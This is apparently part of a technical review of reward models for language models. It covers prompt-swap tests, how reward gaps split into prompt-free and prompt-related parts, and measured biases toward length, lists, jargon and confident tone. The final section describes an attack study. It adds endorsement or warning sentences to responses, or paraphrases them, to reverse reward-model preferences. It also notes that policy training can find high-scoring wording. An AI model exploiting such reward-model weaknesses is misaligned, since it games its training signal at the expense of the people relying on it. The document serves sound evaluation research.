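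This is not the only optimal split. For example, W̃ might favour y₁ with a probability of 80% for two equally common pairs. We could then choose d so that the prompt-related part favours y₁ 60% of the time in one pair and 40% in the other. Z would still favour y₁ half the time overall and be independent of W̃, so neither the conditions nor the entropy rules out this split. Requiring an average of one half for each pair separately is a sensible extra condition because it treats all pairs alike, but it doesn't follow from the information-theoretic problem.

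### Finding d

The average of σ(Δr − d) falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find the d at which it equals one half. If all scores lie between r_min and r_max, this d lies between −(r_max − r_min) and r_max − r_min. It also lies between the smallest and largest gaps, which gives a narrower starting interval. For the gaps +6, −2 and −2, the search begins as follows.

| Interval | d tried | Average of σ(Δr − d) | Half to keep |
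|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 6 | 2 | 0.34 | lower |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | 0.41 | lower |
| −2 to 0 | −1 | 0.51 | upper |
| −1 to 0 | −0.5 | 0.45 | lower |

Ten steps narrow the interval to a width of 0.008. Each step takes almost no compute because it only recomputes the logistic function. Most of the compute is used before the search, when the reward model scores both responses under every sampled prompt. Ten extra prompts require 20 extra scores per pair, but the method doesn't need a second reward model.

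A small sample of prompts also makes d noisy. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, its average over ten prompts has a standard error of about 0.6, and d will be uncertain by a similar amount.

### Which prompts count, and how much

So far, every prompt has counted equally in the average. The definition instead weights each prompt x by P(x | y₁, y₂), the probability that the prompt was x given the two responses. Mao and colleagues estimate this average by drawing prompts at random and weighting each by P(y₁, y₂ | x), the probability of getting these two responses from that prompt.

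With exact weights, this method can classify nearly all of the reward gap as prompt-free. Suppose the two responses contain 500 tokens (words or parts of words) in total, and each token is on average 10% more probable under the original prompt than under another prompt. The original prompt then gets about 5 × 10²⁰ times as much weight as the other. The weighted average, d, is therefore almost identical to the original gap, which leaves a prompt-related gap of almost zero.

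"Prompt-free" can mean that the preference is predictable from the responses alone, or that it stays the same when the prompt changes. Two responses about Canberra reveal much about the question, so a reader who sees only the responses can often guess the prompt and then the preference. But the reward model may still have used the prompt, and its preference might reverse under another one. A prompt swap tests for this by scoring the same responses under a different prompt. The second meaning is therefore the one that matters for a reward model that ignores what the user asked. Mao and colleagues note that the prompt-free reward can be closely tied to the total reward when the prompts that go with a response vary little in the data.

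The generation probabilities are often unknown, for example when people wrote the responses. In that case, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and the sampled prompts a total weight of 1 − p. The table shows the effect of p when the gap is +3 under the original prompt and 0 under all the sampled prompts.

| Weight p on the original prompt | Prompt-free gap d | Prompt-related gap under the original prompt |
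|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |

This reward model strongly prefers one response under the original prompt and is indifferent under every other prompt, so its preference clearly comes from the prompt. Yet depending on p, the method can attribute any share of the reward gap to the response alone, including all of it at p = 1. Mao and colleagues do not report the value of p they used or how many prompts they sampled, so the size of their prompt-free gaps is hard to interpret.

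Comparing prompt-free gaps between pairs is more reliable than relying on the sizes of the gaps, as long as p stays the same and is well below 1. When p is close to 1, ranking pairs by their prompt-free gap gives almost the same order as ranking them by their total gap.

### Artificial prompt-response pairs

Giving the other prompts substantial weight causes a different problem, because most randomly chosen prompts have nothing to do with the responses. The reward model then has to score mismatches, such as an essay on Canberra as an answer to a request for computer code. Few preference pairs contain such mismatches, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the model treats plausible answers.

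Even with reliable scores, it isn't clear what the gap should be when both responses are useless. A reward model could reasonably score them equally, or give a higher score to the better-written one or to the one that wastes less of the user's time. If the essay still scores higher when the prompt is a request for code, we can't tell from the size of d whether the model ignored the prompt or scored the quality of the writing because neither response helps.

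Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran tests in which they replaced the prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." They warn that this may make the input unlike what the model was trained on. They also don't derive from the form of the loss how far scores should fall under a wrong prompt, and they say their argument about prompt offsets doesn't predict it.

Their test design includes closer substitutes, such as prompts with similar wording or meaning, prompts of similar length, and requests for a related task. Similar prompts should produce more plausible combinations of prompt and response. But if the substitute is a paraphrase of the original, a good reward model will still prefer the same response, and the method will count that preference as independent of the prompt. The most informative substitutes, which random sampling will seldom find, are prompts that both responses could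 plausibly answer but that call for the opposite choice, like the one-word prompt and the essay prompt.

### Sums, products and cycles

We can always split the reward gap for a single pair into a response-only part, d, and a prompt-related part, because we can choose any d and assign the rest to the prompt. But the two parts can be hard to interpret. Suppose a reward model favours the longer response under every prompt, with a gap of +6 under one prompt and +2 under another. If d is the average gap, 4, the prompt-related gaps are +2 and −2. The second prompt only weakens the bias towards length, but the −2 could be misread as a preference for the shorter response. Mao and colleagues argue in an appendix that their training method has similar benefits even when the additive form does not hold. This supports the method but does not make the two parts easier to interpret.

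A reward model can have a large prompt-related gap and still be wrong about what users want. For example, it could prefer long responses for long prompts and short responses for short prompts. The decomposition measures how much the preference changes with the prompt, not whether it changes correctly.

There is also a problem with combining pairs. Theorem 1 assumes that the prompt-free part comes from a score for each response, b(y), so that the prompt-free gap is a difference between two such scores. But the search finds d separately for each pair, and the results may not fit together. Consider three responses under three equally likely prompts, with these invented scores:

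| Prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

A leads B by 5 under two prompts and trails by 10 under the third, which gives d = 3.9 in favour of A. By the same calculation, B leads C by 3.9 and C leads A by 3.9. No single score per response could produce these gaps. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with prompts in place of voters. Averaging each response's scores across prompts avoids it, since all three responses have a mean of 5.

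The cycle can't arise if every response appears in only one pair, because scores can then be chosen to match any gap. It could arise in datasets built from rankings of several responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single score fitted to comparisons with a hidden context ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the other alternatives. This suggests another way to obtain one score per response. We could treat the prompt as the hidden context, collect the reward model's own preferences under many prompts, and fit a scorer to them that sees only the responses. This scorer would rank A, B and C equally and could never produce a cycle. But the theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be compared, so applying it to a whole dataset would require even more artificial combinations than the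 search for d.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, instead of swapping prompts. They use the prediction error to measure how well the response reflects what the user wanted, with a lower error indicating a closer match.

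The training data contain 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt should share whatever the prompt asked for, while differences in their length and tone should largely cancel out. Lu and colleagues also assume an additive form, here for the numerical representation of a response, which they treat as the sum of one part determined by the user's intention and another determined by artifacts such as length. They assume that the artifacts are independent of the prompt. A request for a one-word answer violates this assumption, because the length of a good response then depends on the prompt.

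Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. For each pair, a language model rewrote the chosen response in a different style while keeping its factual content. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. However, its accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They take this as evidence that the decoder's signal complements human preferences. We would also expect this result if both responses in a pair are usually on topic, since the prompt can then be recovered about equally well from either.

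Safety is difficult for this approach because a refusal can appear less relevant to a harmful request than an answer that complies. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one.

The decoder measures how much a response reveals about its prompt, without using the reward model. It therefore can't measure how much of a given reward model's score depends on the prompt, which is what the decomposition's d was meant to capture.

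### Why the prompt-related part is not used as the score

Mao and colleagues' finished reward model still outputs the full score, not just the prompt-related part, even if the prompt-free part contains the bias. They use the swapped combinations only during training, to characterise the reward model when deciding which preference pairs to train on next. They update the model only on the original pairs, which people labelled. They criticise training directly on mismatched prompts and responses because it can disturb the meaningful preferences in the data.

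The worked example shows a stronger reason not to score by the prompt-related part alone. With gaps of +3 and +1, the reward model prefers y₁ under both prompts, but the prompt-related gap is −1 under the second, so scoring by that part would reverse a preference that may well be correct. The method causes such reversals because the prompt-related gap must average zero across prompts, even if one response is better under every prompt. If a response scores 2 points higher than a copy full of spelling mistakes whatever the prompt, then d = 2 and the prompt-related gap is always 0, so the score would no longer penalise the mistakes.

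## How much do trained reward models depend on the prompt?

Published results from prompt swaps seem to conflict, largely because the tests measured different things. One test measured the reward gap between two responses, which stayed about the same under unrelated prompts, as if the reward model ignored the prompt. Another measured the score of each response, and nearly every response scored far lower under a prompt that was not its own.

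### Reward gaps under random prompts

Mao and colleagues tested how much QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, depends on the prompt. They took preference pairs from two of its training datasets and computed the reward gap between the responses in each pair, both under the original prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred near their original values, though Mao and colleagues show this only in a plot, without a summary statistic. They conclude that the responses dominate the reward gap, even in some models that lead common benchmarks.

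If a reward model mainly checked whether a response did what the user asked, its gaps should change a lot under random prompts, which neither response answers. The result is therefore good evidence that this model's reward has a large prompt-free part. It is weaker evidence that the model makes mistakes, since some prompt-free reward is legitimate. The spread of gaps across prompts also matters as much as the mean, because gaps of +8 and −2 under two prompts have the same mean as two gaps of +3.

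The choice of data is a bigger problem, because the model had already seen these pairs with their labels and may have memorised which responses won. A memorised gap would persist under any prompt. The model might depend more on the prompt when it scores new responses, and repeating the swap on held-out pairs would test this.

### Removing the question from a maths problem

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the prompt from the input to reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. These models learn from solutions labelled right or wrong, so the argument about two responses sharing one prompt does not directly apply to them. The researchers tested both outcome models, which judge a solution as a whole, and process models, which score every step. For the process models, they used the score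 of the last step.

They used the reward models for best-of-n sampling with the question, without it, and with questions and solutions shuffled so that they no longer matched. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | With question | Without question | With wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
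| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the four reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points. The smaller Skywork model lost only 0.4 points, but its full gain was only 2.1, so it lost about a fifth.

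The Skywork differences are also small enough to be noise. For the 1.5B model, deleting the question raised accuracy on two benchmarks and lowered it on the other two. One benchmark, MATH500, has 500 problems, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 1.6 points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent more than whether it follows from the question. The question still affects these models, though. A model that ignored it would pick the same solutions whichever question came first, but the two Llama models did slightly worse than no selection when given the wrong question. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also changed the 1.5B Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did.

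The Llama results are roughly what we should expect from a model that checks solutions against the question. When the model is given the wrong question, every candidate answer is wrong, so its picks should be about as accurate as random ones.

Deleting the question probably matters so little because a maths solution often restates it. A solution that begins "Tom had 12 apples and gave away 5" already contains most of the problem, and many errors, such as 12 − 5 = 8, are visible without the question. The reward model needs the question mainly to catch solutions that misread it, for example by subtracting 5 apples that Tom received. We can't extend the result to an instruction such as "answer in one word", because nothing in a four-paragraph essay that ignores the instruction would show that it had been given.

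### Attention to the context

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how a reward model divides its attention among the context (the prompt and any earlier conversation), the response, and the special markers around them. In a transformer, attention weights set how much each earlier position in the text contributes to the current one. The researchers measured attention from the last position because the reward model computes its score there. They used an 8B Llama model trained on Anthropic's HH dataset.

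The special markers took between 60% and 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. Dou and colleagues stress how little remained for the context, and they develop a training method that increases it. However, they plotted the context as five separate segments. Together, these received about 5% to 22% of the attention, compared with 6% to 20% for the response, and the context received more than the response in five of the seven groups of layers. The context's small share therefore doesn't show that the model ignores it, since the response's share was also small.

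Attention weights are weak evidence of influence on the score. The internal state at each position can include information from everything before it. The marker at the end of the context, which took 27% to 40% of the attention, may carry a summary of the context, and the states at the words of the response may carry information about how well those words fit the context. The score could therefore depend heavily on the prompt with almost no direct attention to it. A position can also receive a large weight without affecting the score.

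Dou and colleagues also report that their reward model attends more to the context in pairs it judges correctly. But the attention shares they plot for this comparison add up to about one within the context for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they show which parts of the context receive attention, not how much the context receives in total.

In a second experiment, Dou and colleagues measured the context's influence more directly by deleting it step by step from the beginning and recording how often the model still preferred the chosen response.

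| Share of the context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Deleting the first 90% of the context lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and deleting another 7% lowered it by 6.6 more. The contexts in this dataset include earlier turns of conversation, and Dou and colleagues found that the text relevant for judging the response tends to come near the end. Deleting from the beginning therefore removes the latest request last, and the steep drop at the end suggests that the model does use that request. Still, with 3% of the context left, the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing, so it could predict many of the labels from little more than the response.

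Dou and colleagues also edited some contexts by hand so that a good response no longer suited them. In one case the reward rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95, when it should have dropped. We can't tell from a few chosen cases how common this is. But this test avoids the weaknesses of the others, because the edited context is still plausible and it is clear which way the score should move.

### Scores under the wrong prompt

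Modrzejewski and Radzikowski swapped prompts on a larger scale, and their results look like the opposite of those for QRM-Llama3-8B. They scored 1,038 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, each under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. They also tried three related prompts that a language model had written to ask for something else. The table gives the average drop in score, in standard deviations of the scores under the original prompts.

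| Reward model | Drop under random prompts | Own prompt scored highest | Drop under related prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 99% | 2.16 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 98% | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 88% | 1.08 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.65 | 99% | 1.90 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 99% | 2.16 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 94% | 1.77 |

With one right prompt and four wrong ones, a model that ignored the prompt would match a response to its own prompt 20% of the time by chance. Even the Tulu model did so 88% of the time. The size of the penalty varies a good deal between models, and parameter count alone doesn't explain the differences. On HelpSteer, an earlier dataset of the same kind, two reward models with about 70 billion parameters had penalties of 1.99 and 3.79.

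Two controls indicate that the models responded to the match between a prompt and a response. Paraphrasing the prompt moved the scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, so sensitivity to wording does not explain the drops. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite stock reply, the original prompt ranked first in only 19% to 21% of cases, so the results do not come from some prompts receiving higher scores in general.

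The drop shrinks as the substitute prompt gets closer to the original. When the substitute was a sub-question of the original, the drop was only 0.70 to 1.29 standard deviations. This is reasonable, because a response to the whole question often answers the sub-question too.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with a single fixed instruction. The scores still clustered by original prompt because responses to the same question resemble each other. On HelpSteer, however, the scores no longer reliably showed which questions had received good answers. The correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating, which had been between 0.40 and 0.58, fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

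Reward models learn to penalise a mismatch between prompt and response even though both responses in a preference pair are usually on topic. Three of the six models in the table (the two Skywork models and Tulu) learned from preference pairs, and the other three learned from ratings of single responses. To compare the two kinds of training, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with different losses. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the average drop under random prompts was 1.88 standard deviations for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 2.00 for one with 1.7 billion. With a regression on the ratings, the drops were 2.51 and 2.75.

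Training on preference pairs is therefore enough to make a reward model substantially penalize responses written for a different prompt, even though none of the training pairs contained such a response. The penalty most likely comes from the underlying language model's existing knowledge of how answers fit questions.

The size of the penalty also depends on formatting. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the marker that closes the response, the penalty fell from 3.16 to 0.51 for the newer Skywork model and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. These models were trained to produce their score at that marker, so without it the score comes from a position where they weren't trained to produce one. A researcher who makes a small formatting mistake could wrongly conclude that a reward model ignores the prompt.

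### Why the score can fall while the gap stays the same

The three-part form of the score, r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y), shows how both kinds of result can hold. When another prompt x′ replaces x, the score of a response changes by

[ a(x′) − a(x) ] + [ c(x′, y) − c(x, y) ].

The prompt-free part b(y) is the same under both prompts and drops out. The change in the gap between two responses is

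[ c(x′, y₁) − c(x, y₁) ] − [ c(x′, y₂) − c(x, y₂) ].

If a change of prompt lowers both responses' scores by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. Suppose that y₁ scores 4 and y₂ scores 1 under their own prompt, and −6 and −9 under a request for computer code. Each response loses 10 points, so a test based on scores shows a large effect of the prompt. The gap is 3 under both prompts, so a test based on gaps shows no effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that tests based on reward gaps detect mismatches specific to one response, but not shifts that both responses share.

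When the prompt changes, responses written for the original prompt tend to all become off topic. A reward model can therefore be excellent at matching responses to their prompts and still choose between two on-topic responses by their length. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning usually depend on the choice between on-topic responses, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. Penalising irrelevance discourages the policy from drifting off topic but doesn't discourage it from padding its answers.

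Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 163 conversations with several turns and deleted everything before the user's last message. This moved the score of the final response by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on which of 17 models scored it. Dou and colleagues found that deleting half of the context lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The studies used different models and different deletions, but a single model could produce both results, because accuracy depends only on the gaps between responses' scores, which can stay the same when the scores move together.

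### Do the gaps really stay the same?

An equal penalty for both responses would fully reconcile the results of the two prompt swaps, but the penalties are not equal for the six models in the table.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how steeply the score rises with the human rating among responses to the same HelpSteer prompt. A penalty shared by all those responses would not change this slope. The table gives the slopes in standard deviations of the score per standard deviation of the rating.

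| Reward model | Slope under own prompt | Slope under random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Every slope fell by at least half, and three became negative. A change in the overall spread of the scores could shrink a slope but not reverse its sign, so the gaps themselves must have changed in those three models. Under the wrong prompt, these models tended to give lower scores to the responses that people had rated higher. One possible reason is that a good answer is specific to its question, so it looks more out of place under a different question than a vague answer does.

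On HelpSteer2, the slopes were also lower under random prompts than under the original prompts, but all stayed positive, ranging from 0.06 to 0.23. The Tulu model's slope changed least, from 0.30 to 0.23, and the model had the smallest penalty for a wrong prompt. Of these models, it behaves most like QRM-Llama3-8B.

Mao and colleagues' finding thus does not hold for reward models in general. QRM-Llama3-8B may depend unusually little on the prompt, or its gaps may have persisted because they were measured on pairs from its training data. Running both measurements on the same models, using pairs none of them had seen, would help decide between these explanations.

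A change in the gap under random prompts does not prove that the reward model judges well either, because there is often no correct preference between two useless responses.

### Prompts that call for a different choice

A more informative test keeps both responses on topic and changes the prompt so that the user should prefer a different one. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, does this for differences in style. Each item has four responses, and a language model wrote a separate prompt for each, requesting that response's style. In one item, the responses define armed robbery. A terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one fits a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

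Neither penalizing irrelevance nor always favoring long or short answers helps much here. For any two of the responses and the prompts written for them, a score that ignores the prompt ranks the responses the same way under both prompts. It is therefore right for one prompt and wrong for the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50% whatever it rewards.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right in 70.0% of comparisons. It did better on chat and safety (73% each) than on writing (68%) and reasoning (66%). The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B was right in 64.7%.

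These figures limit how often the prompt can have changed the model's choice. Let p₂ be the share of response pairs that a model ranks correctly under both prompts, and p₀ the share that it ranks wrongly under both. In all other pairs, the same response wins both times. If every pair appears under both prompts, the accuracy is

p₂ + ½ (1 − p₂ − p₀),

and an accuracy of 70% gives p₂ − p₀ = 0.40. The newer Skywork model must therefore have switched correctly in at least 40% of pairs. In up to 60% of pairs, it may have preferred the same response whichever style the user asked for.

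The same model matched 99% of responses to their own prompts in the experiment with random substitutes. It nearly always detects what a response is about, but it is much less reliable at changing which on-topic response it scores higher when the request changes.

Some errors may not come from the prompt-free part of the reward. A language model wrote the prompts, and in some items two responses may suit the same request equally well. The reward model may also have interpreted the request correctly but misjudged the style of a response. Reporting how often the same response wins under both prompts would separate these cases better than average accuracy does. The prompts in *RMGAP* also state the user's preference explicitly, so the results don't measure how well a model infers an unstated one.

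*RMGAP* also includes two paraphrases of each prompt, which should leave the preferred response unchanged. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a preference pair if an edit that preserves the meaning reverses its preference. In 2023, Shen and colleagues had already described such reversals as reward inconsistency and found that they lowered the quality of RLHF. However, a reward model that ignores the prompt will pass any test that only paraphrases the prompt, because the rewording cannot affect its preference. A paraphrase test is therefore informative only alongside prompts that should change the preferred response.

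The six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested all did worse on RewardBench 2's Precise_IF part, which tests exact instructions, than on its Focus part, where length and formatting help to predict the label. They were right in 30% to 49% of cases on Precise_IF, where guessing among four responses gives 25%, and in 51% to 97% on Focus. Some of this difference must be because Precise_IF is harder, since a model may read an instruction about the number of words or letters and still fail to count them.

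## Which response features do reward models favour, and when is that an error?

Reward models often favour longer answers, lists, technical vocabulary, broad statements and a confident tone. People also like some of these features. To tell whether a preference is an error, we need to know how much the feature itself changes the score, what people think of it, and whether the model still favours it when a user asks for the opposite.

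### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest way to measure a preference for length is to compare the average scores of long and short responses. But long responses may also be more accurate or better written, and the comparison would credit all of that to length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, estimate a causal effect instead:

E[ r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0)) ].

Here y(1) is a response with the feature, and y(0) is the same response without it. A dataset contains only one of the two, so a language model has to write the other.

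Such rewrites have side effects. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing these two scores would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to begin with a vowel again. This second rewrite also had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

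Rewriting twice works if the side effects are the same in both directions and their contribution to the score doesn't depend on the feature. Correcting typos meets the first condition. Changes in length are less certain to meet it, because a language model may add examples and technical terms when it lengthens an answer and will tend to remove them when it shortens one.

### Length

Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length when they used double rewriting than when they compared averages. They suggest that the length bias of leading reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it.

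In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same method but added human judgements. They produced 100 pairs of responses for each of five features and collected three human votes on each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference dataset. On average, these models scored the longer response higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the majority of raters preferred it in only 33.7%.

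The two studies are compatible. A rate of 60.1% is not far above 50%, as we would expect if length has a small effect on the score. The larger problem is that people disliked the added words, but the reward models did not penalise them.

The raters often disagreed with one another, though. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three voted the same way in about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority. Three coin flips would all match 25% of the time, but the raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. Random votes make the verdict on any single pair unreliable, but they pull the majority's rate towards 50%, so they can't explain a rate as low as 33.7%.

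Some newer reward models penalise length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models, four of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For a set of school maths problems, they paired an incorrect solution (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words), and then with a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise correct solutions but usually chose the padded ones, so it was rewarding their length. Several of the newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded.

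Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The padding may also have introduced mistakes, because a small language model (8 billion parameters) wrote the longer versions. Reward models that penalised those mistakes would then appear to penalise length.

The strength of the preference for length also depends on which responses we compare. Across RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they include the prompt offset a(x). When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. The same-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling, which also compares responses to the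 same prompt.

### Lists, bold type and factual errors

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred the response with more structure, such as a numbered list, in 89.5% of pairs, and human raters did so about as often. The two disagreed on 12.6% of pairs. Two judges who each favoured lists this often, but independently, would disagree on 19%, so most of the agreement comes from a shared liking for lists. The appendix prints the instruction for removing agreeable language in place of the one for removing structure, probably through a copying error, so the exact instruction used to remove structure is uncertain.

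Rewarding a feature that people like can still do harm if that feature outweighs correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the description wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

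The *RM-Bench* benchmark tests for this. Each prompt has a good and a bad response, and the bad one typically contains a factual, mathematical or coding error. Both responses come in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. The good response has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the bad response has the more elaborate style in the Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

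The table combines results from Liu, Yao and colleagues, *Patterning in Practice* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in percent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Skywork dataset | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
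| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

In 2024, the model with the best overall score did worse than guessing on the Hard comparisons, getting only 28.4% right for maths and 30.7% for code. The best model in the table now reaches 93.5%, but ordinary training of Gemma 2 9B on a widely used dataset still produces a model that does worse than guessing. The training data can't be the only factor, since the Skywork-V2 models based on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by 16 points on Hard despite coming from the same training pipeline.

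A reward model's Hard score can rise even if its bonus for style hasn't shrunk. Suppose a model adds 1 point for elaborate formatting and deducts 0.5 for a factual error. It will prefer an elaborately formatted response with the error to a plain, correct one. A better model that deducts 2 points for the same error will choose correctly, even though it still adds 1 point for formatting. The Hard score measures the preference for style relative to the ability to detect errors, and the Normal scores show that this ability has improved a great deal.

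Hard accuracy also can't detect a bias against elaborate style, because a rule that always chose the plainer response would score 100%. SOLAR seems to have this bias, since it does better on Hard than on Easy. Arena-StyleConflict, a test set that *BiasReducer* (2026) built from real votes, has the same problem. In each pair, people preferred the shorter response, and the other is at least 1.3 times as long with at least as much Markdown. These pairs avoid the side effects of rewriting, but they can't show whether a reward model penalises length too heavily.

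### Jargon and vagueness

Reward models and people differ more over jargon than over lists. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models preferred the response with more technical vocabulary in 47.5% of pairs, and the raters did in 20.9%. The models and raters disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If they had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on 49%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which response the raters preferred.

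The vague rewrites replaced a few specific claims with many general ones at roughly the same length. The questions were about research on language processing. The reward models preferred the vague response in about 61% of pairs and again disagreed with the human majority on more than half. However, the three people who voted on these pairs also wrote the study, and they regarded vagueness in such answers as a clear flaw. Independent experts might have been more forgiving.

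The training data partly explain the reward models' preference for jargon, but the imbalance is small. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, when only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen response 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for human raters and +0.36 for reward models, so the reward models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked on balance.

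Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, which read the prompt and both responses and pick the better one. These judges disagreed most with the raters on length and vagueness, so the problem isn't limited to models trained to output a score. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently.

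### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same wrong answer with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* ran a more aggressive test on pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly. It added a warning to the better response, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users". It tried up to five combinations of such sentences on each pair and counted a success if any combination reversed the preference.

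The same study searched for paraphrases that would reverse a preference. It found the words that most influenced the score, asked GPT-4o to replace them without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times. The table shows the share of correctly ranked pairs that each method reversed in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH dataset and in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Reward model | Method | HH | TruthfulQA |
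|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Added sentences | 36.0% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrase | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Added sentences | 33.1% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Paraphrase | 37.8% | 64.1% |

These success rates come from a deliberate search, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording would change a preference. They do show that many correct rankings depend on details of wording. Training a policy is also a search for wording that scores well, though by a different method.

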